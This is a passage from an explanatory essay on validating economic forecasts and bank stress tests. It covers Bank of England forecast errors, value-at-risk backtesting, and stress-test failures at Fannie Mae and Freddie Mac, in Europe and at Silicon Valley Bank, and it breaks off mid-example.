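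Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, replies that a scenario traces the effects of one risk, whereas a probability range gives a view of all the possible outcomes together. Somebody also has to choose the scenarios, and the ones left out may matter. She would keep the ranges and combine them with scenarios, using newer statistical methods that rely less on judgement.

David Hendry and John Muellbauer make a related objection in the Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting*. They think fan charts can be sound if the underlying model is robust and estimates variance accurately. Scenarios need a good model too, and they write that a scenario is "worse than useless" if the change it describes would shift the model's equations. They also say that the Bank, when challenged to test its forecasting model on 1970s data, answered that the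 period was not relevant. Yet the 1970s had a war, an energy crisis and then high inflation, much like 2022.

Bernanke's proposal has another drawback. If a central bank published only scenarios, no one could run the kind of check on them that the Bank ran in 2005. Publishing the error record would partly solve this problem, because outsiders could use it to build a range like the Fed's and see how often outcomes fell inside.

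### Sorting the errors by cause

Bernanke also wanted the Bank's staff to explain large forecast errors. In their first full attempt, the January 2026 report, they distinguish four sources of error. Shocks can hit after the forecast. The conditioning assumptions can be wrong. These are the paths the Bank takes as given, such as energy prices and interest rates from financial markets or the government's announced tax and spending plans. Statisticians can revise the data. The models, or the judgements that staff and committee members add to them, can be wrong.

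The Bank of England attributes about 4 points of the 8.2-point miss to energy prices. The gas price it assumed in August 2021 for the third quarter of 2022 was 77% below the actual price. World export prices explain nearly 1 more point by the Bank's usual rules, and roughly 2 more because companies passed on higher costs faster and more fully than those rules assumed. Higher interest rates worked in the opposite direction by holding inflation down. Markets had expected the Bank to raise its rate by 0.45 points, but it raised it by 5.15 points.

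The energy error resembles a stress scenario that was too mild, since the Bank gave its models a path for energy prices that was far too low. The extra 2 points from export prices are a consequence-model error, because the models would have predicted too little inflation in Britain even with the right world prices. Firms and households may also behave differently once inflation is high, and the Bank's main models cannot represent this change because they are linear.

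Model faults probably mattered more after the peak. Since mid-2021, the two-year-ahead forecasts have been too low by an average of nearly 2 percentage points for inflation and nearly 3 for wage growth. The conditioning assumptions explain little of this. Energy prices fell faster than several of the forecasts assumed, which should have made those forecasts too high. Staff think a likely cause is that inflation raised people's expectations and pushed up wages, which then raised prices further. In one model, this effect added nearly 1 percentage point to inflation in late 2023.

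This sorting itself depends on models. To estimate energy's contribution, staff reran the August 2021 forecast through a model they had improved after the episode. Shocks and wrong assumptions are also hard to separate, because the invasion of Ukraine was a shock that threw the forecast off largely by making its assumed gas price wrong.

Whether a shock was foreseeable matters less for a stated range than the Bank's report might suggest. An unforeseeable shock is a fair excuse for a central forecast that missed, but a 90% range is supposed to leave room for shocks. The report measures the size and causes of the errors, but it does not evaluate the fan charts or count how many outcomes fell outside the published ranges.

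### Accurate compared with other forecasts

The Bank's defenders point out that others did no better. The 2026 report compares the Bank's forecasts from 2015 to 2025 with several alternatives, including an autoregression, a simple statistical model that predicts a variable from its own recent values. For inflation one year ahead, the autoregression's RMSE was about 20% higher than the Bank's, and that of outside forecasters was about 10% higher. At two and three years, all three had almost the same RMSE. For unemployment, the autoregression was more accurate than the Bank at horizons up to a year.

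In her own test, Coroneo compared the Bank's inflation forecasts for 2014 to 2023 with those from an autoregression and a "random walk", which assumes that the latest inflation rate will continue. In the turbulent second half of the period, the Bank's average miss four quarters ahead was 2.4 percentage points, against 2.8 for the autoregression and 3.1 for the random walk. Three years ahead, the autoregression was slightly more accurate than the Bank. Each half had only 20 quarters, and whether the Bank's lead in the second half was statistically significant depended on how heavily she penalised large errors and whether she treated forecasts that were too high or too low as worse. Professional forecasters' errors were mostly indistinguishable from the Bank's.

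This is a good defence of the Bank's competence, because it shows that none of the forecasters or methods compared could have prevented the Bank's surprise. But the benchmarks are common ones, not necessarily the best available. Abiry and colleagues cite Jennifer Castle and co-authors, who found that methods for detecting breaks in trend as they happen could have beaten the Bank's forecasts after the pandemic.

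The fact that other forecasters made the same error is a weak defence of a bound, because an outcome beyond a stated limit still exceeds it even if every rival missed it too. Agreement among forecasters may also reflect shared assumptions. Coroneo suggests that outside forecasts may have resembled the Bank's partly because they used the same market expectations for interest rates.

### Daily loss limits at banks

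Forecasts of inflation two years ahead yield very few independent outcomes, while trading banks get a new outcome every working day. Their standard measure is value at risk, the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only a small share of days. If a bank's one-day value at risk is $50 million at the 99% level, it should lose more than $50 million on about one trading day in 100, or two or three times in a year of 250 trading days.

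In 1995 the economist Paul Kupiec published a test of whether the number of exceedances fits the promised rate. Suppose a bank has x exceedances in n days and promised a rate of p. Kupiec's statistic is

LR = 2 × [ x ln((x/n) / p) + (n − x) ln((1 − x/n) / (1 − p)) ]

The formula compares how well the observed rate and the promised rate explain the count. (When x is zero, the first term is zero.) The statistic is zero if the two rates match and grows as they move apart. In a large sample, a correct model would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time.

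Over 250 days at the 99% level, a model with six exceedances has a test statistic of 3.56 and passes, while one with seven has 5.50 and fails. A model with no exceedances has 5.03, so the test also rejects models for being too cautious. A model passes with one to six exceedances, even though six is more than twice the expected number.

Kupiec's test ignores the order of the exceedances. In 1998, Peter Christoffersen introduced a test for whether they cluster. It compares the share of ordinary days that are followed by an exceedance with the share of exceedances that are followed by another. If the model adjusts properly to changing markets, the two shares should be about the same, because yesterday's loss should already have raised today's limit. The test measures how much better two separate probabilities fit the record than a single one, and the threshold is again 3.84.

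For the bank with six exceedances in 250 days, Christoffersen's statistic is about 0.3 if they are scattered through the year with no two on consecutive days, and about 38 if they fall on six days in a row. Both patterns pass Kupiec's test equally, but in the second the bank's model failed for more than a week just when it was needed. Christoffersen also showed that adding the two statistics tests the rate and the clustering of exceedances together. His basic test compares each day only with the day before, so it can miss exceedances that come every second or third day.

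Bank supervisors use a cruder rule, set in 1996 by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the international standard-setter. It counts the days out of 250 on which a bank's loss exceeded its 99% value at risk. Up to four exceedances put the bank in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone. Under the original rules, a bank had to hold capital of at least three times its average ten-day value at risk. Five exceedances normally raised the multiplier to 3.4, nine raised it to 3.85, and ten or more raised it to 4. A bank in the red zone therefore needed a third more capital than a bank in the green zone with the same measured risk.

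The Swiss bank UBS was far beyond the red line during the financial crisis. It reported 29 exceedances for 2007 and 50 for 2008, when a correct model would have produced two or three a year. Kupiec's statistic for 29 exceedances in 250 days is about 92, but the counts alone were enough to show that the model had failed.

A basic limitation of backtesting is that it counts losses only after they have happened. The count also leaves out their size. A loss of $51 million and a loss of $5 billion each count as one exceedance of a $50 million limit, though only the second might bankrupt the bank.

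### Why extreme bounds are hard to test

UBS's results were so bad that any test would have flagged them, but moderately wrong models are much harder to detect. If exceedances are independent, the binomial distribution gives the chance that a model falls in each Basel zone after 250 days.

| True coverage | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (as promised) | 89% | 11% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 44% | 53% | 3% |
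| 97% | 13% | 65% | 22% |

A correct model has an 11% chance of five or more exceedances in a year, which would take it out of the green zone. The chance of this happening at least once in five separate years is 43%. A model with 97% coverage produces three times as many exceedances as it should, yet it stays in the green zone 13% of the time. A model that produces twice as many as it should stays there 44% of the time.

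Moving the boundary would reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other, while more data would reduce both. With 1,000 days and a limit of 18 exceedances, the chance of failing a 99% model and the chance of passing a 97% model would each be roughly 1%. But 1,000 trading days is four years, and a bank will probably have changed both its model and its investments by then.

A perfect record establishes less than it seems to. Suppose a system has a failure rate of p on each independent trial. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is approximately

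p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. After 250 days without an exceedance, the upper limit is 1.2%, so even a flawless year does not quite establish the promised 1%. That takes 300 trials. To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs 30,000 trials without a single failure. The same arithmetic applies to an AI developer that tests a safeguard 300 times and never sees it fail. The true failure rate could still be 1%, even if the tests are independent and closely resemble real use.

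Clustering makes all these figures worse. Suppose a bank's bad days come in blocks of five, so that its model fails on every day of a trading week or on none. A year of 250 days then contains only 50 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate after a clean year rises from 1.2% to 6%. False alarms also become more common. If each week has a 1% chance of being bad, the long-run exceedance rate is still the stated 1%, but two bad weeks are enough to put the bank in the red zone. This happens in about 9% of years, compared with 0.03% when the days are independent.

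Overlapping forecasts cause a similar problem. In 2005 the Bank of England simulated unbiased forecasts with overlapping errors, like those that arise when a forecaster predicts annual growth every quarter. A standard test for bias should have given false positives 5% of the time, but with 20 forecasts it gave them 37% of the time. A common correction for overlap lowered this only to 24%, and even with 1,000 forecasts the corrected test gave false positives 10% of the time.

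A forecaster who looks two years ahead gets roughly one independent outcome every two years, however often they update the forecast. To show with 95% confidence that outcomes exceed a two-year-ahead bound no more than 1% of the time, the forecaster would need about 300 independent outcomes, none of which exceeded the bound. Collecting them would take about 600 years.

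## When bank stress scenarios were too mild

Supervisors can study the times when actual conditions were harsher than their stress scenario, since waiting to learn whether a scenario was harsh enough would take centuries. In the worst US case, the companies being tested passed every quarter until the government had to rescue them.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from lenders and guarantee them to investors. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of US mortgages. In 1992 Congress created a regulator for them, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and told it to base a capital requirement on a stress test. The test took almost a decade to build and came into force in 2002. That year three prominent economists wrote, in a paper that Fannie Mae published, that a company meeting the standard had an "effectively zero"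 risk of insolvency. Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control, and the Treasury eventually put $187.5 billion into them.

In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), Frame, Gerardi and Willen rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business. They could then change one assumption at a time and see what the test would have shown.

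The law told OFHEO to find the worst losses on record for loans made over at least two consecutive years, in neighbouring states with at least 5% of the US population. It settled on loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984, of which 14.9% defaulted within ten years. For house prices it used the path of roughly the same region from 1984 to 1993. In this scenario prices rise by 2% over the first ten quarters and only then start to fall, ending 11% below their peak. From late 2006, the same agency's national index fell by 18%. (The index that the Federal Reserve now uses shows a fall of 31%.)

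Frame and colleagues criticize OFHEO's scenario for having house prices rise in the first ten quarters, because borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan. They do not blame OFHEO for missing the depth of the slump, since the national indices had never recorded such a fall and the credit rating agencies missed it too. They add that a scenario extreme enough to rule out failure might cost more than the stability was worth.

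### A model that stood still

OFHEO's consequence model gave each loan two scores every quarter, one for default (D) and one for early repayment (R). It calculated the scores from the loan's age, its size relative to the value of the house, the chance that the borrower now owed more than the house was worth, and a few other characteristics. The probability of default in that quarter was

P(default) = e^D / (1 + e^D + e^R)

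When both probabilities are small, adding 1 to D multiplies the chance of default by about 2.7. Loans for more than 90% of the house's value added 0.233 to D, while loans for 60% or less subtracted 1.150. The difference is 1.383, and e^1.383 is about 4, so in the model the larger loans were about four times as likely to default as the smaller ones.

House prices also affected the loss on each default. OFHEO assumed that a repossessed house would sell for 61% of its estimated value, and that foreclosure and upkeep would cost 20% of the debt. If the borrower owes 80% of the estimated value, the sale recovers about 76% of the debt, and the total loss is about 44% of the debt before unpaid interest, discounting and insurance. If the house's value then falls 18% and the debt is unchanged, the loss rises to about 57%.

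OFHEO estimated the numbers in its default model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated them. Frame and colleagues removed scenario error by feeding the original model the actual path of house prices and interest rates. The model still predicted that about 0.5% of loans would default within two years. The actual rate was about 2% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008, so even a regulator who had foreseen the slump exactly would have expected only a fifth to a quarter of the defaults.

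Re-estimating the same equations every quarter, using the latest seven years of data, was enough to roughly halve the forecast errors after 2006. By the end of 2008, in the updated model, loans for more than 90% of a house's value had 16 times the default risk of the safest group, instead of four times.

A third version added credit scores, missing paperwork on borrowers' incomes, unemployment and county-level house prices. It predicted the jump in defaults in 2006 and 2007, but later predicted too many. Most of the improvement came from local unemployment and house prices. Credit scores and paperwork hardly improved the forecasts, even though lax lending is the popular explanation for the crisis.

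### Dividing the blame

The law already required the companies to hold capital of 0.45% against their guarantees, so the stress test could serve as a warning only once it projected losses above that level. The date when that happened depends on the model and the house prices.

| Model | With OFHEO's house prices | With actual house prices |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
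| Re-estimated | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Almost a year earlier |
| Re-estimated, with extra variables | Near the end of 2007 | By the third quarter of 2006 |

The original test would have given a warning in the quarter when the companies failed. Either replacing the house prices or re-estimating the model would have moved the warning three quarters earlier. Making both corrections and adding the extra variables would have moved it to two years before the failure, so the errors compounded each other.

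The stale model caused much of the underestimate of losses. Using OFHEO's mild house prices, the original model put losses in the third quarter of 2008 at 0.51% of the loans. Re-estimating the model raised this to 1.7%, and adding the extra variables raised it to 3.7%. The paper gives no single split between scenario and model, and none exists, because the effect of each correction depends on whether the other has been made. But a harsher scenario alone would have left most of the defaults unexplained.

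These results are reconstructions that use a commercial dataset in place of the companies' own records. The researchers also chose their extra variables after the crisis, when people knew more about what drives defaults. OFHEO could have re-estimated the old equations at the time, without this hindsight.

Neither correction fixes a third flaw, which is that OFHEO tested only the loans already on the books, as if the companies would add no new ones for ten years. More than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not have included them. Even the best version of the model implies that the companies could have survived with no capital if the same slump had come two years earlier, which Frame and colleagues consider implausible. Including future loans would have required guessing their number and risk. Congress's audit office advised against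 doing so in 2002 because it considered such assumptions "inherently speculative".

### Why nobody updated the model

The 1992 law required the test to be public, open to comment, and specific enough for anyone with the data to run it. OFHEO's acting director told Congress in 1999 that the model "can't be a black box". The agency published every equation and parameter as part of a formal rule, so any material change to the model meant changing the rule. Frame and colleagues think publishing these details would also have let the companies take on risks that the model missed.

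Political pressure also discouraged changes. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, and OFHEO depended on Congress for its annual budget. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, its initial 2005 budget required its director to be replaced before the agency received the money.

Opponents of the Federal Reserve's plan to publish its own models can fairly cite this case, since the Fed also proposes to consult on every material change. But the case is weaker evidence against publication than it looks, because an agency this dependent on Congress might not have changed a secret model either.

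### Scenarios drawn from history

One failure could be bad luck, so Alfaro and Drehmann's comparison is useful because it covers 43 banking crises in 30 countries, starting in 1974. They asked how a stress test based on each country's own history would have performed just before each crisis.

For every crisis, they built a simple model in which economic growth depends only on its own recent values and a random shock. They used only data from before the crisis. Their scenario was the largest negative error the model had ever made for that country, whether or not it coincided with a banking crisis. They applied this shock a year before the crisis began and compared the resulting drop in growth with the actual one.

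| Crises | Number | Share worse than the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| All | 43 | 67% |
| Before 2007 | 32 | 56% |
| 2007–08 | 11 | 100% |
| After three years of growth above 2% | 29 | 83% |
| After three years of growth below 2% | 14 | 36% |

The scenarios underestimated the damage most when the crisis followed good economic times. Part of this difference may come from how Alfaro and Drehmann measure the drop. They start from the growth rate a year before the crisis, and a fast-growing economy has further to fall. The 2007–08 result doesn't depend on this difference, because all 11 countries did worse than their scenarios, including several that had been through earlier crises.

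The models also tended to break down around crises. In 28 of the 43 crises, the statistical relationship that had described growth beforehand stopped holding for at least a year. Alfaro and Drehmann's model has one variable and leaves out both government rescues and the damage failing banks do to the economy. Alfaro and Drehmann doubt that larger models would do better, since a model with hundreds of equations needs all of them to still hold in a crisis.

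Many supervisors set the shock at a multiple of the standard deviation, the typical size of past surprises. This is more fragile than using the worst error on record. The shocks in one British exercise for the International Monetary Fund were about three standard deviations. If the standard deviation of growth surprises is 1 percentage point, such a scenario cuts growth by 3 points. If the standard deviation halves after a calm decade, the scenario cuts growth by only 1.5 points, even if the economy is no safer.

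Longer historical records help in designing stress scenarios. Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England pointed out in 2009 that the swings in British output and share prices were enormous by the standards of the previous ten years, but unremarkable in records that go back to 1857 for output and 1693 for shares. But data that old may not apply to a modern economy, so a supervisor has to choose between them and recent data that contain no disasters.

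### Why tests look best just before a crisis

More than a third of the countries in Alfaro and Drehmann's sample published stress tests in an IMF assessment between 2005 and mid-2007, and the overwhelming majority concluded that their banks were robust. Borio and colleagues argue that this was "an accident waiting to happen". They describe a "paradox of financial instability", in which the system looks strongest when it is most vulnerable.

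A lending boom raises the price of houses and shares. Higher prices make borrowers' debts look small relative to what they own, so few default, and banks report high profits and healthy capital. Markets are calm, so measured risk is low. A stress test starts from these figures, so the bank enters the imaginary recession with plenty of capital and apparently safe loans. Only a huge shock would then do much damage, and during a boom such a shock looks absurd.

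Interbank lending is one example. Before August 2007, the gap between the three-month interbank lending rate and the expected overnight rate hovered between 0.1 and 0.15 percentage points. It later rose above 3 points. In 2006, bankers would have dismissed a scenario with a 3-point gap as implausible, because it was at least twenty times the normal level and had no precedent in recent data.

The models make this worse because most are linear, so doubling the shock only doubles the loss. In a real crisis, frightened lenders withdraw funding and banks sell assets into falling markets, so an ordinary shock can bring down a fragile system. Borio and colleagues find that banking crises typically begin near the peak of the cycle in credit and property prices, before output has fallen much. A test that starts with a deep recession therefore often has the order of events backwards.

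They also ran the kind of test that banks used on mortgage-backed securities before the crisis. They treated the securities as corporate bonds with the same credit rating, then assumed the highest default rates ever observed for such bonds, essentially those of the Great Depression, and a price fall three times as large as in the worst year since 1990. Actual prices still fell further for every rating except AAA, the highest. The scenario was extreme for corporate bonds, but the history of those bonds had little relevance to the new securities.

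Borio and colleagues think stress tests are far more useful once a crisis has begun. By then the weak points are visible, balance sheets already look bad, and a severe scenario no longer seems far-fetched. The 2009 US stress test fits their argument well.

### The 2009 test: higher unemployment, lower losses

In early 2009, US regulators tested the 19 largest banks against a recession lasting through 2010. The Federal Reserve (2009) called it a "what if" exercise to gauge how much extra capital the banks might need. Critics said at the time that the adverse scenario was too mild, and they were soon proved right about unemployment. GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), a review by Congress's audit office, shows that unemployment was higher than in the adverse scenario in every quarter of 2009. It averaged 9.5% in the second quarter, compared with 8.8% in the scenario, and 10% in the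 fourth, compared with 9.7%.

The banks nevertheless lost less than the test projected. GAO halved the regulators' two-year loss rates to get a rough estimate for 2009 and compared it with the banks' actual losses.

| Type of loan | Half of the two-year estimate | Actual loss rate in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| First mortgages | 3.5–4.25% | 1.9% |
| Second mortgages | 6–8% | 4.4% |
| Commercial property | 4.5–6% | 2.3% |
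| Business loans | 2.5–4% | 2.5% |
| Credit cards | 9–10% | 10.1% |

House prices explain much of the difference. The scenario had them falling by 21% during 2009, but they fell by about 2%. The regulators had also chosen harsh loss rates. Their overall two-year rate of 9.1% was higher than any US banks had suffered since 1921, including during the Depression, although the scenario described a much milder recession. Several banks told GAO that the loss rates implied a worse economy than the scenario did. The consequence model was too pessimistic, which more than offset the overly optimistic unemployment path. Credit card losses, which depend heavily on whether people have jobs, went slightly above the range.

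The total also doesn't show how badly the test underestimated some losses at GMAC, which financed car purchases. On several types of loan, GMAC lost more in 2009 alone than the test had projected for two years.

Halving a two-year estimate is crude because losses rarely arrive evenly. In a speech, the OCC (2010), another bank regulator, used the same method and found losses far below the halfway mark, but acknowledged that they could still rise. GAO recommended that the Federal Reserve publish a full comparison after the two years ended. According to GAO's later record, the Fed did not do so, choosing instead to disclose the results of new stress tests.

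The test itself helped the banks survive. Regulators told ten of the 19 to raise a combined $75 billion or so, and the Treasury was ready to supply whatever investors would not. Nine raised their share privately, and the tenth, GMAC, took $3.8 billion from the government. Across all 19 banks, core capital, which absorbs losses first, rose by about half during 2009.

### The pandemic: past the bound in two months

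The Federal Reserve published its 2020 scenario in early February, with unemployment rising to a peak of 10%. Unemployment was then 3.5%. In April it reached 14.7%. (The quarterly average, which the scenarios use, was 13%.)

Events had already overtaken the Fed's February scenario, so in early April it designed three more. Its *Assessment of Bank Capital during the Recent Coronavirus Event* (2020) names them after the shape of the recovery. In the V, the economy collapses but rebounds within the year. In the U, the slump lasts longer because outbreaks continue. In the W, a second wave of infections late in 2020 causes a second recession. The Fed kept the falls in share and property prices from the February scenario and lowered the credit ratings of borrowers in the industries hit hardest, such as travel and restaurants.

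| Scenario | Peak unemployment | Fall in GDP | Loan losses | Lowest capital ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 10% | 8.5% | $430 billion (6.3% of loans) | 9.9% |
| V | 19.5% | 10% | $560 billion (8.2%) | 9.5% |
| U | 15.6% | 13.8% | $700 billion (10.3%) | 8.1% |
| W | 16% | 12.4% | $680 billion (9.9%) | 7.7% |

The capital ratios are for all 33 banks combined, which started at 12%. The V-shaped scenario has by far the highest peak unemployment of the four scenarios but the smallest losses of the three new ones, because people who quickly find work again can mostly keep paying their debts. A stated peak is therefore a poor measure of severity unless the duration is also given.

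Randal Quarles, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said in a Federal Reserve (2020) press release that banks could "remain strong in the face of even the harshest shocks". But the assessment found that several banks would come close to their minimum capital in the U-shaped and W-shaped scenarios. The Fed suspended share buybacks and capped dividends. Money and Banking's *Stress tests lack COVID-scale stress* criticised the exercise as too gentle. It quoted Jeremy Stein, a former Fed governor, who worried that the stress test had become "something of a compliance exercise", almost the same words Frame and colleagues had used about OFHEO's test.

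Actual losses were far smaller. US banks as a whole wrote off roughly 0.5% of their loans in 2020 and about half that share in 2021. Even allowing for the wider group of banks, these losses were a small fraction of the 6.3% in the February scenario, which had assumed much lower unemployment.

Public support is probably the main reason. Congress raised unemployment benefits, sent money directly to households and funded loans to small businesses through the Paycheck Protection Program, while many lenders let customers postpone payments. The Fed had left the three government measures out of its estimates because nobody knew how borrowers would respond. The economy also recovered faster than expected. In June 2020 the most pessimistic forecasters thought unemployment would stay above 10% through much of 2021, but it was below 7% by the end of 2020. It is hard to say how much each factor contributed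 because the support also helped the recovery.

The February scenario was meant to show whether banks could get through a deep recession without extraordinary help. They received a great deal of help in 2020, so surviving unemployment nearly 5 percentage points above the scenario's 10% peak doesn't show that the peak was severe enough. The Fed's estimates without most of that help are a better guide. In the W-shaped recession scenario, a quarter of the banks would have had capital ratios fall to 4.8% or lower, against a minimum of 4.5%, before counting any dividends or buybacks.

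## When bank stress scenarios left out the danger

The test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac included the right danger, falling house prices, but assumed too small a fall. A scenario can also be severe in most of its variables while the one that causes a bank to fail barely changes or even improves. European supervisors published two tests like this during the euro-area debt crisis, and the Federal Reserve's scenarios had the same weakness when Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023.

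### Government bonds in the European tests

By mid-2010 investors doubted that Greece and several other euro-area governments could repay their debts, and European banks held large amounts of those governments' bonds. The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) tested the banks that July, and its successor, the European Banking Authority, tested them again a year later.

| | July 2010 | July 2011 |
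|---|---|---|
| Banks with published results | 91 | 90 |
| Pass mark | 6% Tier 1 capital | 5% core Tier 1 capital, a stricter measure |
| Banks that failed | 7 | 8 |
| Total capital shortfall | €3.5 billion | €2.5 billion |
| Average capital ratio, before and after | 10.3% to 9.2% | 8.9% to 7.7% |

The 2011 shortfall was small partly because banks had raised about €50 billion in the first four months of that year. Without that money, 20 banks would have failed the test, and their shortfall would have been €26.8 billion.

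The recession in the 2011 scenario was harsh. According to the European Banking Authority's *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report*, banks had to set aside about €200 billion for bad loans in each of two years, equivalent to repeating 2009 in both years. The tests assumed much milder losses on government bonds. Banks value the bonds in their trading books at market prices. They usually plan to hold those in their banking books to maturity, and don't record every fall in price. In 2010 CEBS marked down only the bonds in trading books, by 23.1% for Greece and 12.8% for Ireland. *EU bank stress tests*, a commentary from the Bank for International Settlements, notes that the vast majority of the bonds were in banking books.

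In 2011 the European Banking Authority did make banks set money aside for bonds in the banking book, based on each government's credit rating. For the lowest rating short of default, it put the probability of default at about 36% and the loss in a default at 40%. The expected loss is

0.36 × 40% ≈ 15%

But a bond either pays or defaults. On these figures, the holder loses either nothing or 40%, and 15% is a weighted average of the two. The stress test used that average, though it was supposed to describe the bad outcome. Across all 90 banks, provisions for government debt came to €11.5 billion, about 3% of the total.

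Neither test assumed that a government would default. The reason in 2010 was partly technical. CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010) explains that the test modelled sovereign risk from market yields, which "implies that sovereign defaults are excluded". The 2011 test left out default for an openly political reason. The European Union had committed to preventing any member state from defaulting, and the European Banking Authority kept its scenario in line with that commitment.

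Both tests also left out the possibility that a bank would run out of cash. In both, borrowing became more expensive for banks but was always available. That was a big assumption, because the banks in the 2011 test got 42% of their funding from wholesale markets and other banks, and these lenders tend to pull their money out quickly.

### Ireland and Dexia

The two Irish banks in the 2010 test, Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland, passed. CEBS said the results suggested "a rather strong resilience" for the banking system, though it warned against complacency. That autumn depositors and other lenders withdrew money from Irish banks, and in November, four months after the test, Ireland agreed an €85 billion rescue with the European Union and the International Monetary Fund. Up to €35 billion of it was for the banks.

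Ireland is only partly a case of an omitted danger, because its banks had also made enormous losses on property loans, which the 2010 test did cover. In the 2011 test, the combined capital ratio of three Irish banks fell from 6.2% to −0.1% before counting new capital. The two tests used different scenarios and different measures of capital, but a change this large suggests that the 2010 test badly underestimated the loan losses. The flight of funding was a separate problem, which the 2010 test was not designed to measure.

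Dexia, a Belgian-French bank, passed the July 2011 European stress test with a capital ratio above 10% in the adverse scenario, more than twice the pass mark. But it relied heavily on short-term borrowing to fund long-term assets, and lenders became unwilling to renew their loans. In October, Belgium bought Dexia's Belgian retail bank for €4 billion, and Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of the remaining group's borrowing.

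Adding a Greek default to the 2011 test would probably not have made Dexia fail, although critics concentrated on that omission. The two Belgian banks in the test held about 4% of the sample's €98 billion of Greek government debt, or roughly €4 billion, so losing half of it would have cost them €2 billion. Dexia had well over €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, so even if it had borne the whole loss, its capital ratio would have fallen by less than 2 percentage points. A default that spread to larger countries would have cost far more. But Dexia ran short of funding first, and marking down bonds in a capital test would not have shown how soon its lenders would withdraw.

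The European Banking Authority warned in its report that a worse debt crisis could put pressure on funding, and that such indirect effects might matter more than direct losses on the bonds, but the warning did not affect which banks passed.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors, and its parent company's assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. Most of the bank's deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover in full, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and customers began to withdraw money.

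On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss and wanted to raise new capital. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and management expected them to withdraw more than $100 billion the day after. Together these amounts were roughly 85% of the bank's deposits, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's own review. In 2008, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion of deposits over 16 days. California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March.

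The Fed had never stress-tested the company. Fortune (2023) reports that its average assets reached the $100 billion threshold only at the end of 2021, too late for the 2022 test. According to the Federal Reserve, the company's first test would have been in 2024 because of a transition period and a two-year cycle for banks of its size. Under the rules in place before Congress and the Fed loosened them in 2018 and 2019, the first test would have been in 2020.

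An earlier test would probably have looked at the wrong risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* notes that government bond yields fell to very low levels in the Fed's severe scenario for 2022. CU Times (2023) found that short-term rates had fallen in almost all of the Fed's scenarios, apart from those of 2013 and 2015. The ABA Banking Journal (2023) attributes this to the Fed building its scenarios around unemployment, since interest rates usually fall in a recession. But between early 2022 and May 2023, the Fed raised its rate by 5 percentage points without a recession.

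The company's board also limited interest-rate risk only for a gradual 1-percentage-point fall in rates over a year, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*. In March 2022 the company began removing the hedges that protected its income against rising rates. Another internal measure, which tracked the long-term value of the balance sheet, showed the danger and had exceeded its limit on and off since 2017. Management responded in April 2022 by assuming that deposits would stay longer, which lowered the measured risk but not the actual risk.

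### Whether a capital test would have caught the run

At the end of 2022 the company's capital ratio was 12.1%, well above the required 7%. If it had been required to include losses on the bonds it classed as available for sale, the ratio would have been 10.4%, still comfortably above the minimum. But it had classed most of its bonds as held to maturity, and neither ratio included losses on those. These losses were about $15 billion before tax, more than the company's $13.7 billion of core capital. Much as in the European tests, the capital measure excluded the category with the largest losses.

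A stress test that assumed sharply rising rates and valued every bond at its market price would have shown that Silicon Valley Bank was close to insolvent, but it would not have predicted the run. The Fed's test follows capital over nine quarters, while the bank lost its funding in two days. Whether depositors flee also depends on what they know and whom they talk to, and the bank's customers were a tight network of companies and investors who withdrew their money together.

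A liquidity test was better suited to catching the run. CU Times quotes a banking industry group that said the bank would have passed one "with flying colors", but the result depends on the version of the test. The Fed calculates that in February 2023 the company held 102.5% of the liquid assets it would have needed under a reduced rule for banks of its size, but only 82.6% of what the full rule required. The company would have needed about $14 billion more to meet the full rule, a tenth of the money that depositors withdrew or were expected to withdraw in two days. The full rule would have revealed a weakness, but complying with it would not have saved the bank.

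The company failed its own liquidity tests. At the end of August 2022, it was about $18 billion short of what it would need in a 30-day crisis. In October it changed some of its assumptions, which reduced the modelled need by roughly $13 billion. It also assumed that much of the outflow would come only after day 30, and supervisors found too little support for that assumption.

The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* acknowledge that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", though the review suggests they would have made the bank more resilient. The old rules would also have required the bank to test itself against scenarios built around its own weaknesses, which might have helped more than the Fed's standard recession scenario.

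### More severity in the same direction

Making the Fed's recession deeper would not have exposed Silicon Valley Bank. Suppose a bank has $14 billion of capital, and its losses in billions of dollars are

loss = 0.5 × rise in unemployment + 5 × rise in interest rates

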